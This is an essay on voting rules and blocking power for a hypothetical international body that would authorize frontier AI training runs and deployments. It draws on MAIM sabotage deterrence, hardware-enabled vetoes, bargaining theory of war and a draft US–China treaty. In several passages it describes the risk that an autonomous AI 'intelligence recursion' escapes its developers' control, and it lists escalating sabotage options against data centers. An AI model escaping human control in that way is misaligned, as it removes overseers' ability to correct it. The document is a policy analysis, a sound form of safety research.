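# Voting Rules and Blocking Power in Bodies That Authorize Frontier AI Development

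## What an authorizing body would decide, and why rivals want a vote

An authorizing body for frontier AI would be an international council or agency with the power to permit or refuse particular projects. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, which a small number of companies, mostly American or Chinese, train in very large data centers. An authorization is the body's formal permission for one specified project, training run or deployment. No international body is known to have this power as of December 2026, though there are proposals for one, including a draft US–China agreement.

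The case for such a body starts from the danger of sabotage. A state that fears another state's AI project (a rival) has ways to sabotage it. If the rival had a vote on whether the project could go ahead, it might leave an approved project alone. The state that wants the project (the developer state) would then know, before it spent the money, whether the project had been approved.

### The threat of sabotage

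*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gave this danger its usual name, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

The argument begins with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would speed up every kind of weapons research at once. A state that had it alone might learn to track an enemy's missile submarines or shoot down its missiles, and fear of nuclear retaliation would no longer hold that state back. Promises of peaceful use would not help much. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) remarks that Russia would take no comfort from such a promise by the United States.

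The project could also go wrong for everybody. On this view, the most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy and each generation designs the next. Humans would supervise very little of it, and the developer state might lose control of the result. Rivals therefore have reason to fear the project whether or not the developer state keeps control, and even its allies have reason to fear that it won't.

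Frontier projects are also easy to damage. The data centers are large, hot and visible from orbit, and no existing defense protects a building above ground from hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and that it would still remain exposed to insiders and hackers. They describe the measures a rival could take, in order of escalation. The first is espionage, followed by covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often. Next are open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missile strikes on data centers, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

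MAIM is modeled on nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, but under MAIM a rival acts first, to stop a project before it finishes. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a project to end if even one capable state judges its risk unacceptable. Each of those states therefore already holds a crude veto, which it can exercise by attacking the project with malware or missiles.

Several critics doubt that the threat would work. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and colleagues argue that a state that gives up its project for fear of sabotage loses about as much as it would if it were sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. David Abecassis objects that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja, who report both objections, reply to Abecassis that most projections allow months to years, though they name none. They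 reply to Rehman and colleagues that a racing state would have to divert money into hardening its data centers, and that its refusal to negotiate would make its intentions plain. That last reply seems right, but it is a better argument that threats slow a determined state down than that they stop it.

The historical precedents are also mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues point to Stuxnet, the computer worm that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment, and to American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear program. The second case somewhat weakens their argument, since Washington never attacked and China tested a bomb in 1964. The threat seems serious enough to worry a developer state but too uncertain for either side to base its plans on.

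### Projects that rivals have approved

Under MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilizing AI projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacks a data center that only serves consumers. They suggest that the threat of sabotage gives a rival leverage to demand inspections. AI systems might do the inspecting, reading code on site and reporting only whether the project complies, so that no secrets leak. At the end of the paper, they imagine a recursion that does go ahead, slowly and under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and a negotiated sharing of the benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise present deterrence as a step toward agreements that states can enforce.

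The idea of the approved project comes from this sketch, which doesn't say who would supervise or how the supervisors would settle a disagreement. An authorizing body with a voting rule is one way to answer both questions.

Inspections let a rival see what a project is doing, but if the rival objects, it must still either tolerate the project or attack it. A rival might therefore also want a vote, which would let it block the project by refusing authorization. Refusal requires almost no resources, takes effect before the training run begins, and carries little risk of starting a war, whereas a saboteur has to trust its spies and guess how the other side will respond. The appeal of a vote depends on the developer state obeying the result.

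States that cannot sabotage AI development want a seat for a different reason. A loss of control would endanger them too, and a vote may be the only influence they can get. Including them complicates the design, because equal votes would give some blocking power to states that have no threat of sabotage to give up in exchange.

### What the body would vote on

Four decisions are the obvious candidates for a vote. They differ in how much members would know when they voted and whether they could reverse the decision later.

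- Starting a training run. Training is the long computation that produces a model. The members would know least at this point, since the results of a run are hard to predict. But a refusal here comes before anything dangerous exists.
- Raising a compute limit. Compute is the computing power that goes into a model, and the body might cap it for every project and lift the cap in steps. Hendrycks and colleagues would have governments treat advanced chips much as they treat enriched uranium. A higher cap that applies equally to everyone still favors whichever state has the most chips.
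- Deploying a model. Release to the public is the visible form. A company can also put a model to work inside its own laboratory, and that is where a recursion would happen, so a rule that covered only public release would miss the use that rivals fear most.
- Releasing weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model, retrain it or strip out its safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that publication is irreversible, and that later improvements can make a model more capable than it was when its developers tested it.

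A body that wrongly refuses a training run can still authorize it six months later, but it has no way to reverse a release of weights that it wrongly permitted. This is some reason to require more votes to permit a release than to refuse a training run, although a developer state in a close race may consider a six-month delay very harmful.

### Votes needed and votes that block

Suppose a body has n members with one vote each, and a proposal needs k votes to pass. The blocking minority, the smallest group that can stop a proposal, is n − k + 1 members, because if that many withhold their support, at most k − 1 votes remain. Raising the requirement by one vote therefore shrinks the blocking minority by one member. If the rule counts votes out of the whole membership, a member who abstains or is absent has the same effect as one who votes no.

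Take a body of ten. The developer state has three reliable allies, the rival has three, and two members belong to neither camp.

| Votes needed | Blocking minority | What the rival needs in order to block |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | All three allies and one unaligned member |
| 7 | 4 | All three allies |
| 8 | 3 | Two allies |
| 9 | 2 | One ally |
| 10 | 1 | Nobody else |

When approval takes seven votes, the rival's camp can stop the developer state's training run even if both unaligned members favor it, because the run then has only six. Blocking power is a member's ability, alone or with others, to stop a proposal from passing.

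The rival's camp can block almost any proposal with its four votes, but it needs seven to adopt one, such as a lower compute limit or an authorization for a project of its own. Even with both unaligned members, it has only six. This becomes a serious problem once a project is under way. If the body authorized the run last year, with one of the rival's allies voting in favor, and tests now produce alarming results, an order to halt the run is a new proposal that the developer state's own camp of four can block. A rival that could have prevented the run may therefore be unable to stop it, unless the authorization expires on a fixed date and needs a fresh vote.

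The outcome also depends on who writes the proposal. If only the developer state may draft the application, the other members choose between its text and the default, which is whatever happens to the project when the body reaches no decision. The example assumes that a project may not proceed without authorization. If it could proceed by default, the rival would need seven votes to stop the run.

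The voting rules most often considered for international bodies are consensus, qualified majority, weighted voting and the named veto. Under consensus, a proposal passes if no member formally objects, so one member can stop it, but a member that dislikes the proposal can still let it pass by staying silent. A qualified majority requires some share of the votes above one half, sometimes with a second condition such as a majority within each group of members. Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes according to money, population, computing capacity or negotiation. A named veto lets certain listed states block a proposal however the others vote, so the formula n − k + 1 no longer matters for those states.

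### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments often discuss AI but have delegated little authority over it. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), within about six weeks in the summer of 2026 the G7 leaders met the heads of frontier AI companies at Évian and the United Nations brought all 193 member states to Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. At these meetings, a state could complain about another's training run but could not vote to refuse it.

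The United States and China, the two states that matter most, have begun to talk directly about AI. In May, Beijing announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed on talks between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). A first round took place in September. That month's summit produced a standing dialogue on risks and benefits, due to meet again by November, and a communication channel for serious incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House did not make clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Such a channel could keep a suspected act of sabotage from escalating, but it gives neither government a say over the other's projects.

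The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi asking that the technology remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview afterwards that both sides want a human involved in any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That understanding covers the use of AI in war but not its development. In the same interview, Bessent called the lead of American laboratories the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, and the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips the week of the summit. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

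China has meanwhile founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), written for European standards bodies, reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16 and that eight more joined soon after. These countries include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States. WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out, which is roughly the basic structure an authorizing body would need. SESEC's summary does not include the Council's voting rule, and the work it describes is training people, matching AI suppliers with countries that want AI, and supporting the United Nations, rather than authorizing AI development. WAICO also professes respect for national sovereignty, which would be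 hard to reconcile with any power to refuse a member's project. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) counts 38 founding members and reports that China became the first to approve the agreement in November, when WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational.

An authorizing body is therefore only a design problem for now, and the United States is currently hostile to the idea. If the great powers ever take it up, the voting rule will be among the hardest things to agree on. A rival with too little blocking power has no reason to give up its plans for sabotage, but one with a great deal of it can engage in hostage-taking, which means blocking a project it could accept until the developer state concedes chips, money or delay. The question is how much blocking power would end the threats of sabotage without enabling hostage-taking.

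## How much blocking power a rival needs before it gives up threats

A capable rival can already threaten to sabotage a frontier project, which gives it a crude veto. It will give up that threat only for a vote it values at least as much, and the vote is worth nothing to it unless voting no stops the project.

### What the threat is worth

A rival can influence a state's AI plans by threatening sabotage, even if it never carries out the threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a world in which states restrain themselves because they expect sabotage if they push ahead.

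Research on war gives some idea of how much blocking power a rival should get. The likely winner of a war has more bargaining power and should get the better deal, although both sides do better by settling than by fighting, according to an essay from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC, 2025). By the same reasoning, the better a state's chance of wrecking a data center, the more blocking power it should get.

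Robert Powell's *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996) models two states that take turns proposing how to divide a territory. Each can accept the other's offer, make a counteroffer or attack. The probability of war depends on the gap between what a state has now and what it could expect to get by force. If the gap is small, a state would lose more by fighting than it would gain, and the probability is zero. As the gap widens, one state comes to prefer fighting, and war generally becomes more likely. On this account, an equal balance of power is safe only if the two states also hold equal shares of the territory.

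Powell notes that some scholars of international regimes expect them to break down more often when the benefits they confer don't match their members' power. An authorizing body could give a rival too little power or too much. A state capable of sabotaging the project would be better off relying on its malware if it got only a token vote, and the developer state would be better off outside the body if a state that could never have stopped the project got a full veto.

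### A veto built into the chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) contains the proposal closest to an exchange of threats for votes. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed tamper-resistant processor that would sit alongside an AI chip. It could prove to outsiders what the chip had computed and block computations that broke agreed rules.

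Aarne and Petrie worry that a state with an early lead in AI could use its AI systems to extend the lead until nobody could catch up. One remedy they propose is a mutual veto over development or deployment. In the simplest version, each bloc of states could disable much of the other blocs' AI compute by withholding a license that the chips need to run. A narrower version would cover only training runs that push the frontier and scaled-up deployments of existing models, but it would be harder to implement. They don't expect states to use the veto regularly, but they intend it to give lagging states leverage to get the leaders to slow down or share their technology. They call this a "less explosive" variant of the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) standoff.

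The simplest version still looks more like a weapon than a vote, because withholding licenses could shut down ordinary commercial services as well as the project the rival fears. The narrower version is much closer to authorization.

Aarne and Petrie also explain why a lagging state would press for a veto early. Leading states would much rather offer a "sovereignty guarantee", a promise not to use AI in ways that threaten other states' security, for instance by undermining their nuclear deterrents. They would prefer this because it would let them keep most of the benefits of AI. But a laggard that accepted the promise could be far behind in technology and wealth by the time someone invented a weapon that the promise did not cover. It does better to bargain while its military and economic strength still gives it leverage.

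The hardware would help a refusal take effect, because the chips would accept new rules only with signatures from all the participating states, or a large share of them. A state with its own chip factories could still leave by making chips without the guarantee, but this would take time, and the others could react. The scheme's weak point is that a state could secretly find a flaw that let it get around the restrictions on its own chips, then withhold its signature from any change to the rules that still bound everyone else. Aarne and Petrie concede that this possibility alone might make the scheme unacceptable to key states, and they call guarantees of this kind radical and speculative.

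They expect major states to insist on enough votes to block new rules alone. If a rule needs k of n votes to pass, blocking it takes n − k + 1 votes, not the n − k they give. Without that many, a major state would be exposed to collusion by the other members, who could throttle a type of chip that it mainly uses or force it to share its technology. A state might settle for less if it couldn't tell whether it would usually be in the majority or the minority. This is a guess about what states would ask for, and states might accept less.

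### A model of the exchange

A simple model shows where the limits lie. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are made up.

Suppose a project would do the rival harm H. The rival can attempt sabotage at a cost c, which includes the risk of retaliation, and the attempt succeeds with probability s. Its expected loss is then (1 − s)H + c. If it relies on a vote instead, let b be the probability that its objection stops the project. Its expected loss is (1 − b)H, so it prefers the vote if

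b ≥ s − c/H.

If s = 0.6 and c/H = 0.2, the rival needs b to be at least 0.4 before it gives up threats. It will accept a vote that is less reliable than sabotage at blocking development, because voting spares it the expense and danger of an attack.

The developer state values the finished project at V and loses a further 0.1V in any conflict. If it builds alone and the rival attacks, the project survives with probability 0.4, so building alone is worth 0.4V − 0.1V = 0.3V. If it joins the body and the rival objects to everything, its expected payoff is (1 − b)V. It therefore joins only if b is at most 0.7. Any value of b between 0.4 and 0.7 is acceptable to both sides.

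This range is 0.3 wide, the sum of the two sides' costs of conflict, 0.2 and 0.1. The width is determined the same way in the standard model of war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) considers two states, A and B, where A would win a war with probability p and fighting would cost them c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>. Both prefer peace if A's share of the disputed good lies between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>. The chance of victory determines where the range lies, and the costs determine how wide it is. An authorizing body should therefore be easiest to agree on when sabotage would have high costs for both sides, and hardest when the rival has a low-cost, deniable way to attack.

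The probability b is the chance that the rival's objection produces a refusal, multiplied by the chance that the developer state obeys it, so it differs from the rival's share of votes. If the rival needs an ally that joins it 70 percent of the time, and the developer state obeys 80 percent of refusals, b is 0.56. If the developer state obeys fewer than 40 percent of refusals, this rival would be better off with sabotage under any voting rule, even one that gave it a full veto. Negotiators would have to settle how to enforce refusals before the choice of voting rule mattered much.

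### How often the rival would object

The limit of 0.7 assumes that the rival objects to every project. If it objects to only half of them, joining is worth 0.5V to the developer state even when the rival has a full veto that the state always obeys (b = 1). That is more than the 0.3V from building alone. If the rival objects to a share q of projects, the developer state joins when qb is at most 0.7, so it can tolerate a full veto from a rival that objects to up to 70 percent of its projects. A developer state deciding whether to accept a voting rule should care as much about how often the rival will object as about the formal strength of the rival's vote.

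But this calculation assumes that a rival outside the body would attack every project. Suppose instead that it would attack only the half that it would also have vetoed. Building alone is then worth 0.65V, since half the projects go ahead without an attack and the rest are worth 0.3V each. A full veto, at 0.5V, is now worse than building alone, and the highest acceptable b is back to 0.7. So a full veto suits the developer state only if the rival would block substantially fewer projects than it would otherwise have attacked.

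A rival that can inspect a project and negotiate its terms may approve something that it would have attacked if it knew only what its spies reported. But a rival gives up very little by voting no. In the example, it would attempt sabotage only if sH exceeded c, meaning that the harm was more than about 1.7 times the cost of the attack, but it would vote against a project that threatened far less harm. Even a rival with no interest in extracting concessions might therefore veto many projects that it would never have attacked. It seems very hard to know in advance which effect would be larger.

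### Keeping both the vote and the threat

A rival that joins the council still has its malware and missiles. If it can also keep threatening to use them, it gains by joining however small its blocking power b is, because it can vote no and then attack if it loses. A developer state whose rival was certain to object would have to win the vote and then survive the sabotage, so joining would be worth only (1 − b) × 0.3V to the developer, less than staying out.

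The rival could promise to stop sabotaging projects, but the promise would be hard to keep. Suppose b is 0.4, the lowest value the rival would accept, and the rival loses a vote, so the project goes ahead. Sabotage would reduce the rival's expected harm by 0.6H but bring a loss of 0.2H, so even a rival that had promised sincerely would be 0.4H better off breaking its promise. To deter this, the other members would need a penalty worth at least 0.4H to the rival, such as sanctions or the loss of its seat.

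Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Both sides prefer some agreements to fighting, but no authority can enforce them, and at least one side will later have a reason to cheat. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the same problem underlies disputes over things that cannot be divided, where compromise may seem impossible. Because fighting is costly, some agreement that both sides would prefer always exists even in these disputes, but it is hard to get the states to abide by it. A vote on a single training run raises the same problem, since the body must either permit the run or refuse it. A voting rule can give each side a fair chance of getting its way, but the loser must still be willing to accept the result.

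The best argument for giving a capable rival a full veto seems to be that, if the developer state obeys refusals, no project goes ahead over the rival's objection, so the rival has much less reason to break its promise to give up threats. With any weaker vote, it will sometimes be outvoted on the projects it fears most.

The developer state might also accept a weaker promise, in which the rival leaves alone any project it voted for but keeps its threat against the others. Suppose the rival would have attacked every project outside the body, but inside it objects to only half, and b is 0.5. The developer state can then expect 0.575V even if the rival attacks every project that passes over its objection, which is nearly twice the value of building alone. The rival would also find this promise easier to keep, since it would rarely want to attack a project it had just approved. It could still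 change its mind if a project proved more dangerous than it had seemed.

### When sabotage gets harder

The developer state also has a commitment problem, and it may be the more serious one. A rival that trades its threat for a vote relies on the developer state to keep obeying refusals in later years, when AI may have made the developer state much stronger. Fearon explains preventive war the same way. A rising state may sincerely want to promise restraint, but once it is stronger it will have every reason to demand more. The declining state may then attack early, even if it never expects to be attacked, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later. In Fearon's example, German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power. Russia could have promised not to push too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon claims only that this fear made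 Germany more willing to risk a war, not that it caused the war by itself.

AI could produce a similar shift by making sabotage harder. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect frontier projects to become much more secure, partly because developers could use large numbers of AI systems to fix bugs. Better surveillance might also rule out covert sabotage. Missiles would then be the only threat left, and a rival might fire them at a data center it had wrongly identified as the site of a dangerous training run. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect better algorithms and hardware to eventually make very large data centers unnecessary, which would leave a rival with less to target. They conclude that deterrence by sabotage is likely to be temporary.

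In the model, changing s moves both limits. The other numbers in this table stay the same, and the rival objects to every project.

| Chance that sabotage succeeds (s) | Lowest b the rival accepts | Highest b the developer state accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Suppose the two sides agree on a rule that gives b = 0.6 while s is also 0.6. If hardening later reduces s to 0.3, the developer state would do better to leave the agreement. A rival that expects this has a reason to attack before the hardening is complete.

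In Powell's 2006 paper, a shift of this kind leads to war roughly when the change in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus the two sides save by not fighting. Suppose fighting destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, and one state's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ. If the states care enough about the future, the other state prefers to fight now when Δ(1 − d) > d. If fighting would destroy 20 percent of the value, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. Slower or smaller shifts leave room for a deal.

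Authorizations can themselves shift power between states, because a state with a more capable model has more power in the next negotiation. Fearon (1996) studied this problem with territory, which also makes its owner stronger, in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. If each small gain in territory changes the odds of victory only slightly, the states never fight, and one makes a series of small concessions. War becomes possible if a small gain causes a sudden jump in power, as when a state captures a mountain pass. Powell later found that if fighting always destroys a fixed share of the value, only a fairly large jump makes war certain.

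This favors authorizing AI development in small steps, such as modest increases in a compute limit. A single vote on an intelligence recursion is probably AI's closest equivalent to the mountain pass, since one approval could change the balance of power faster than the states could renegotiate. But even with small steps, a rival could have good reasons to approve every increase and still end up with almost no power. In Fearon's model, a weaker state can similarly keep conceding territory without a war until it is nearly eliminated, if each gain in territory makes a big enough difference to the odds of victory.

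Fearon suggests that the rising state could partly remedy this by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. European powers did something similar in earlier centuries, when a state that had gained territory let its neighbors make gains to compensate. An authorizing body could attach conditions to its approvals, such as requiring the developer state to share access to the resulting model. The rival's vote would then be less likely to lose its value as the project succeeded.

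### Disagreement about the odds

So far both sides have agreed on s, the chance that sabotage succeeds, but they probably wouldn't. Suppose the rival puts it at 0.8 and the developer state puts it at 0.3. The rival then demands a b of at least 0.6, while the developer state refuses anything above 0.4. With these costs, no rule is acceptable to both once the rival's estimate exceeds the developer state's by more than 0.3.

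Disagreements this large are quite plausible, because outside analysts also disagree widely. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is skeptical of the whole approach. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than MAIM's proponents acknowledge, and a rival that cannot tell when a project has become dangerous may attack too late. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* points out that using force to hold AI back also assumes a successful attack would forestall smarter-than-human systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare even in wars involving states with leading cyber capabilities.

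The two governments can't easily settle the matter by talking. Fearon points out that a state has an incentive to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, so its opponent has little reason to believe what it says. A state can also lose an advantage by proving that it has one. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan had excellent intelligence and a good plan, but explaining the plan to the Russians might have ruined it. A rival with hidden access to a developer's network faces much the same problem, since the developer would cut off the access as soon as it found out. The rival might then damage a real project just to prove it could, which would make the body harder to set up afterwards.

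### More than one rival

The model has one rival, and Powell calls having only two states the most significant limitation of his 1996 model. A deal with one rival does not stop another from attacking, so the body would have to satisfy every state that could plausibly sabotage the project.

This might be easier than it sounds, because each capable rival also makes building alone less attractive. Suppose two rivals would attack independently, each with a 0.6 chance of success. The project would survive both attacks only 16 percent of the time. If each attack also caused the developer state a loss of 0.1V, building alone would have a negative expected value. The developer state would then be better off joining any body that might approve the project.

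Giving blocking power to members that couldn't sabotage the project makes it more likely to be stopped, but doesn't raise the developer state's limit. Suppose one capable rival and two states with no means of attack each have a 0.4 chance of stopping the project by objecting. If all three always objected, and their chances were independent, they would stop it 78 percent of the time. The developer state would still face only one saboteur outside the body, so its limit would stay at 70 percent and it would build alone.

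## Consensus: every member can refuse

Consensus reduces the blocking minority to one member. It gives a capable rival a full veto, which would do the most to end that rival's threats, but it also gives a veto to every other member, including those that had no threat to give up.

### Silence, abstention and a vote in favor

Consensus differs from unanimity, though diplomats often use the words interchangeably. Under consensus, a proposal can pass even if a member abstains or stays silent. Strict unanimity requires every member to vote in favor, so an abstention or absence blocks the proposal. Some bodies require unanimity only among the members present and voting, where an abstention doesn't block a proposal.

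The convention that established the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), which regulates fishing around Antarctica, requires consensus on matters of substance but doesn't define it. Goldsworthy (2022), in *Consensus decision-making in CCAMLR*, writes that consensus is usually understood as the absence of a formal objection. Under the convention's text, as published in East Germany's law gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1982), whether a matter is one of substance is itself a matter of substance, so a majority can't avoid the consensus rule by calling a question procedural.

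Under consensus, a government can let a rival's training run proceed and still tell its public that it never voted for the run. Unanimity requires every member to vote yes, which removes this option and lets a ministry veto the project by accident if it misses a deadline.

### A council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft US–China agreement from November 2025, would give each country a veto over almost everything. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. They want to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, so the body they propose would authorize only fairly small projects.

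The draft measures a project by the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) in its training run. It bans runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, requires authorization for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and requires no approval for smaller runs. The ban would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train.

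An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, governs the agreement. It needs consensus for its own decisions, which cover policy, the budget, short-notice inspections and the choice of a Director-General to run the technical staff. With two members, either can block a decision. Amendments also need consensus, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft.

Training runs in the middle band face a stricter test. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the data center and must approve the run in writing before it starts. Either can refuse or demand changes, and either can block the run simply by not signing, so the rule amounts to unanimity. It covers every party's runs, so a French company would need both American and Chinese signatures, while an American company with its government's support would in practice need only the Chinese one.

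Exemptions are easier to get. The technical staff, called the Coalition Technical Body, can exempt activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even for training runs above the ban threshold. The exemption stands unless a Council member vetoes it. Each country can still block a project, but the project goes ahead if neither does.

The veto may also be too broad. The technical body can pause a training run if monitoring finds worrying capabilities, but any Council member can veto the body's decisions, and the draft makes no exception for a member whose own run is at issue. Read literally, the draft would let the United States cancel a pause on an American run. The Chinese inspector would have had to sign off before the run started, but nothing in the article on training lets the inspector withdraw that approval later.

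According to MIRI, the draft acknowledges a right to sabotage facilities that are developing superintelligence, through narrow cyber and military operations, if other methods fail. The definitions tie this right to authorization, because the parties must assume that any development that breaks the training limits without the technical body's permission is aimed at superintelligence. That presumption doesn't apply to authorized projects, so the arrangement comes close to the weaker promise described in the previous section, in which a rival leaves alone the projects it voted for but can still threaten the rest.

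Scher and colleagues keep the Council small partly so that decision-making power matches actual power over AI, and no agreement would work without both countries. They also argue that an agreement is most responsive and flexible when few parties must consent to a change. They expect the Council to add other states with significant power or leverage over AI development, but leave negotiators to choose them. Until then the Council can invite other parties to join its debates and see sensitive information without giving them a vote.

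*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same FLOP limits but lets a majority decide technical changes. Its fifteen-member council seeks consensus for 24 hours and then votes. China or the United States could lose that vote, which probably makes the text much harder for either to sign.

### What each extra member costs

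If each of a body's n members independently consents to a project with probability p, the probability that all of them consent is p<sup>n</sup>, which falls quickly as the body grows.

| Members | Chance of approval if each consents 90% of the time | Consent rate needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 71% |
| 10 | 35% | 93% |
| 27 | 6% | 97% |
| 35 | 2.5% | 98% |

CCAMLR has 27 members, and the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency has 35. If the developer state is a member and is certain to support its own project, the chance of approval rises to 90 percent in a body of two but is still below 3 percent in a body of 35.

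In practice, members don't decide independently. If each member consented 90 percent of the time, but all relied on the same safety assessment and reacted to it in the same way, the chance of approval would be 90 percent in a body of any size. Members also negotiate. Goldsworthy followed the proposals that members formally submitted to CCAMLR between 1982 and 2019 and found that most passed after amendment, generally within two annual meetings. A body of 27 members who each independently consented 90 percent of the time and never bargained would have passed about one in seventeen.

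The table is therefore of little use for routine business, where most governments have no strong view and the sponsor can rewrite the text to suit the few that do. It is a better guide to contested proposals, because each additional government might have its own reason to refuse.

### Permissions and restrictions

Consensus can make a body very cautious or very permissive, depending on what the members have to agree on. If states may develop AI freely until the body restricts them, the most risk-tolerant member can block any restriction. If states need authorization before they proceed, the most cautious or most hostile member can block it.

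In 2018 five members of CCAMLR, the Antarctic marine conservation commission, asked to continue their research fishing for toothfish off East Antarctica for another four years. The plan had strong support in the commission's Scientific Committee, but Russia objected that the boats used different types of gear. Other members replied that many research plans used mixed gear and that the scientists had standard ways to correct for it. According to Goldsworthy, Russia was the only opponent in the commission, but the plan failed in 2018, 2019 and 2020.

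A CCAMLR measure that spread the catch of krill, which many Antarctic animals eat, over different areas lapsed in 2024. Renewing it would have taken consensus, so a state that wanted to fish more freely only had to withhold its agreement. In 2025, boats caught the entire annual quota of 620,000 tonnes so quickly that the fishery closed early for the first time (Marine Technology News, 2025). An expiry date on an AI authorization would instead favor states that wanted the project to end, because any one of them could refuse to renew it.

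A compute limit can raise both problems. Under MIRI's draft, either country can veto raising or lowering the FLOP thresholds. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, after three years a training run at the limit would produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation at the start. The draft restricts research on algorithms to prevent this. If those restrictions failed, the Council would have to keep lowering the limit to maintain its effect, and the less worried government could refuse. The Director-General could still lower it for thirty days in an emergency.

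### The case for unanimity

The classic argument is in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. When a proposal needs k of n votes, E(k) is the harm a member expects from being outvoted, and D(k) is the burden of reaching a decision. E falls as k rises and reaches zero at k = n, since nobody can be outvoted under unanimity. D rises with k, steeply as k nears n, because the last few members know that the proposal can't pass without them and can bargain accordingly. The best rule minimizes E(k) + D(k).

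On this view, the rule should depend on the stakes. For a state that fears extinction or permanent subordination, E is enormous unless k is very close to n. When the vote is on a small increase in a company's compute allowance, the burden of endless negotiation may well be larger than E.

The political scientist Douglas Rae objected that a body can also harm its members by failing to act. E leaves out the harm to a developer state that loses a valuable project because one member refused. Rae showed that simple majority rule is best for a member that minds unwanted action and unwanted inaction equally and can't predict which side it will be on. A developer state might accept that the two are equally bad, but a rival that expects an unsafe run to be irreversible would not.

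Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli's *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2006) makes a different case, starting from the fact that nobody can force a sovereign state to comply. In their model, states vote repeatedly on joint actions. An outvoted state goes along only if it loses less by complying than it expects to gain from the organization's survival. If the members value the future enough, majority decisions can hold. Otherwise the organization has to use unanimity, which never requires a state to take part in something it voted against.

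This applies to frontier AI in one respect. A rival that expects the next authorized project to shift the balance of power against it has little reason to value the organization's future, so it is unlikely to respect a majority vote for that project.

Maggi and Morelli's unanimity rule is self-enforcing because a failed proposal leaves each state free to do what it would have done anyway. But when a state needs consent before it can build, a failed proposal means the developer state must stop. It has lost just as surely as if a majority had outvoted it, and it will obey only if the body's future is worth more to it than the project. Consensus therefore removes the reason to defy the body for rivals that would otherwise be outvoted, but not for the developer state.

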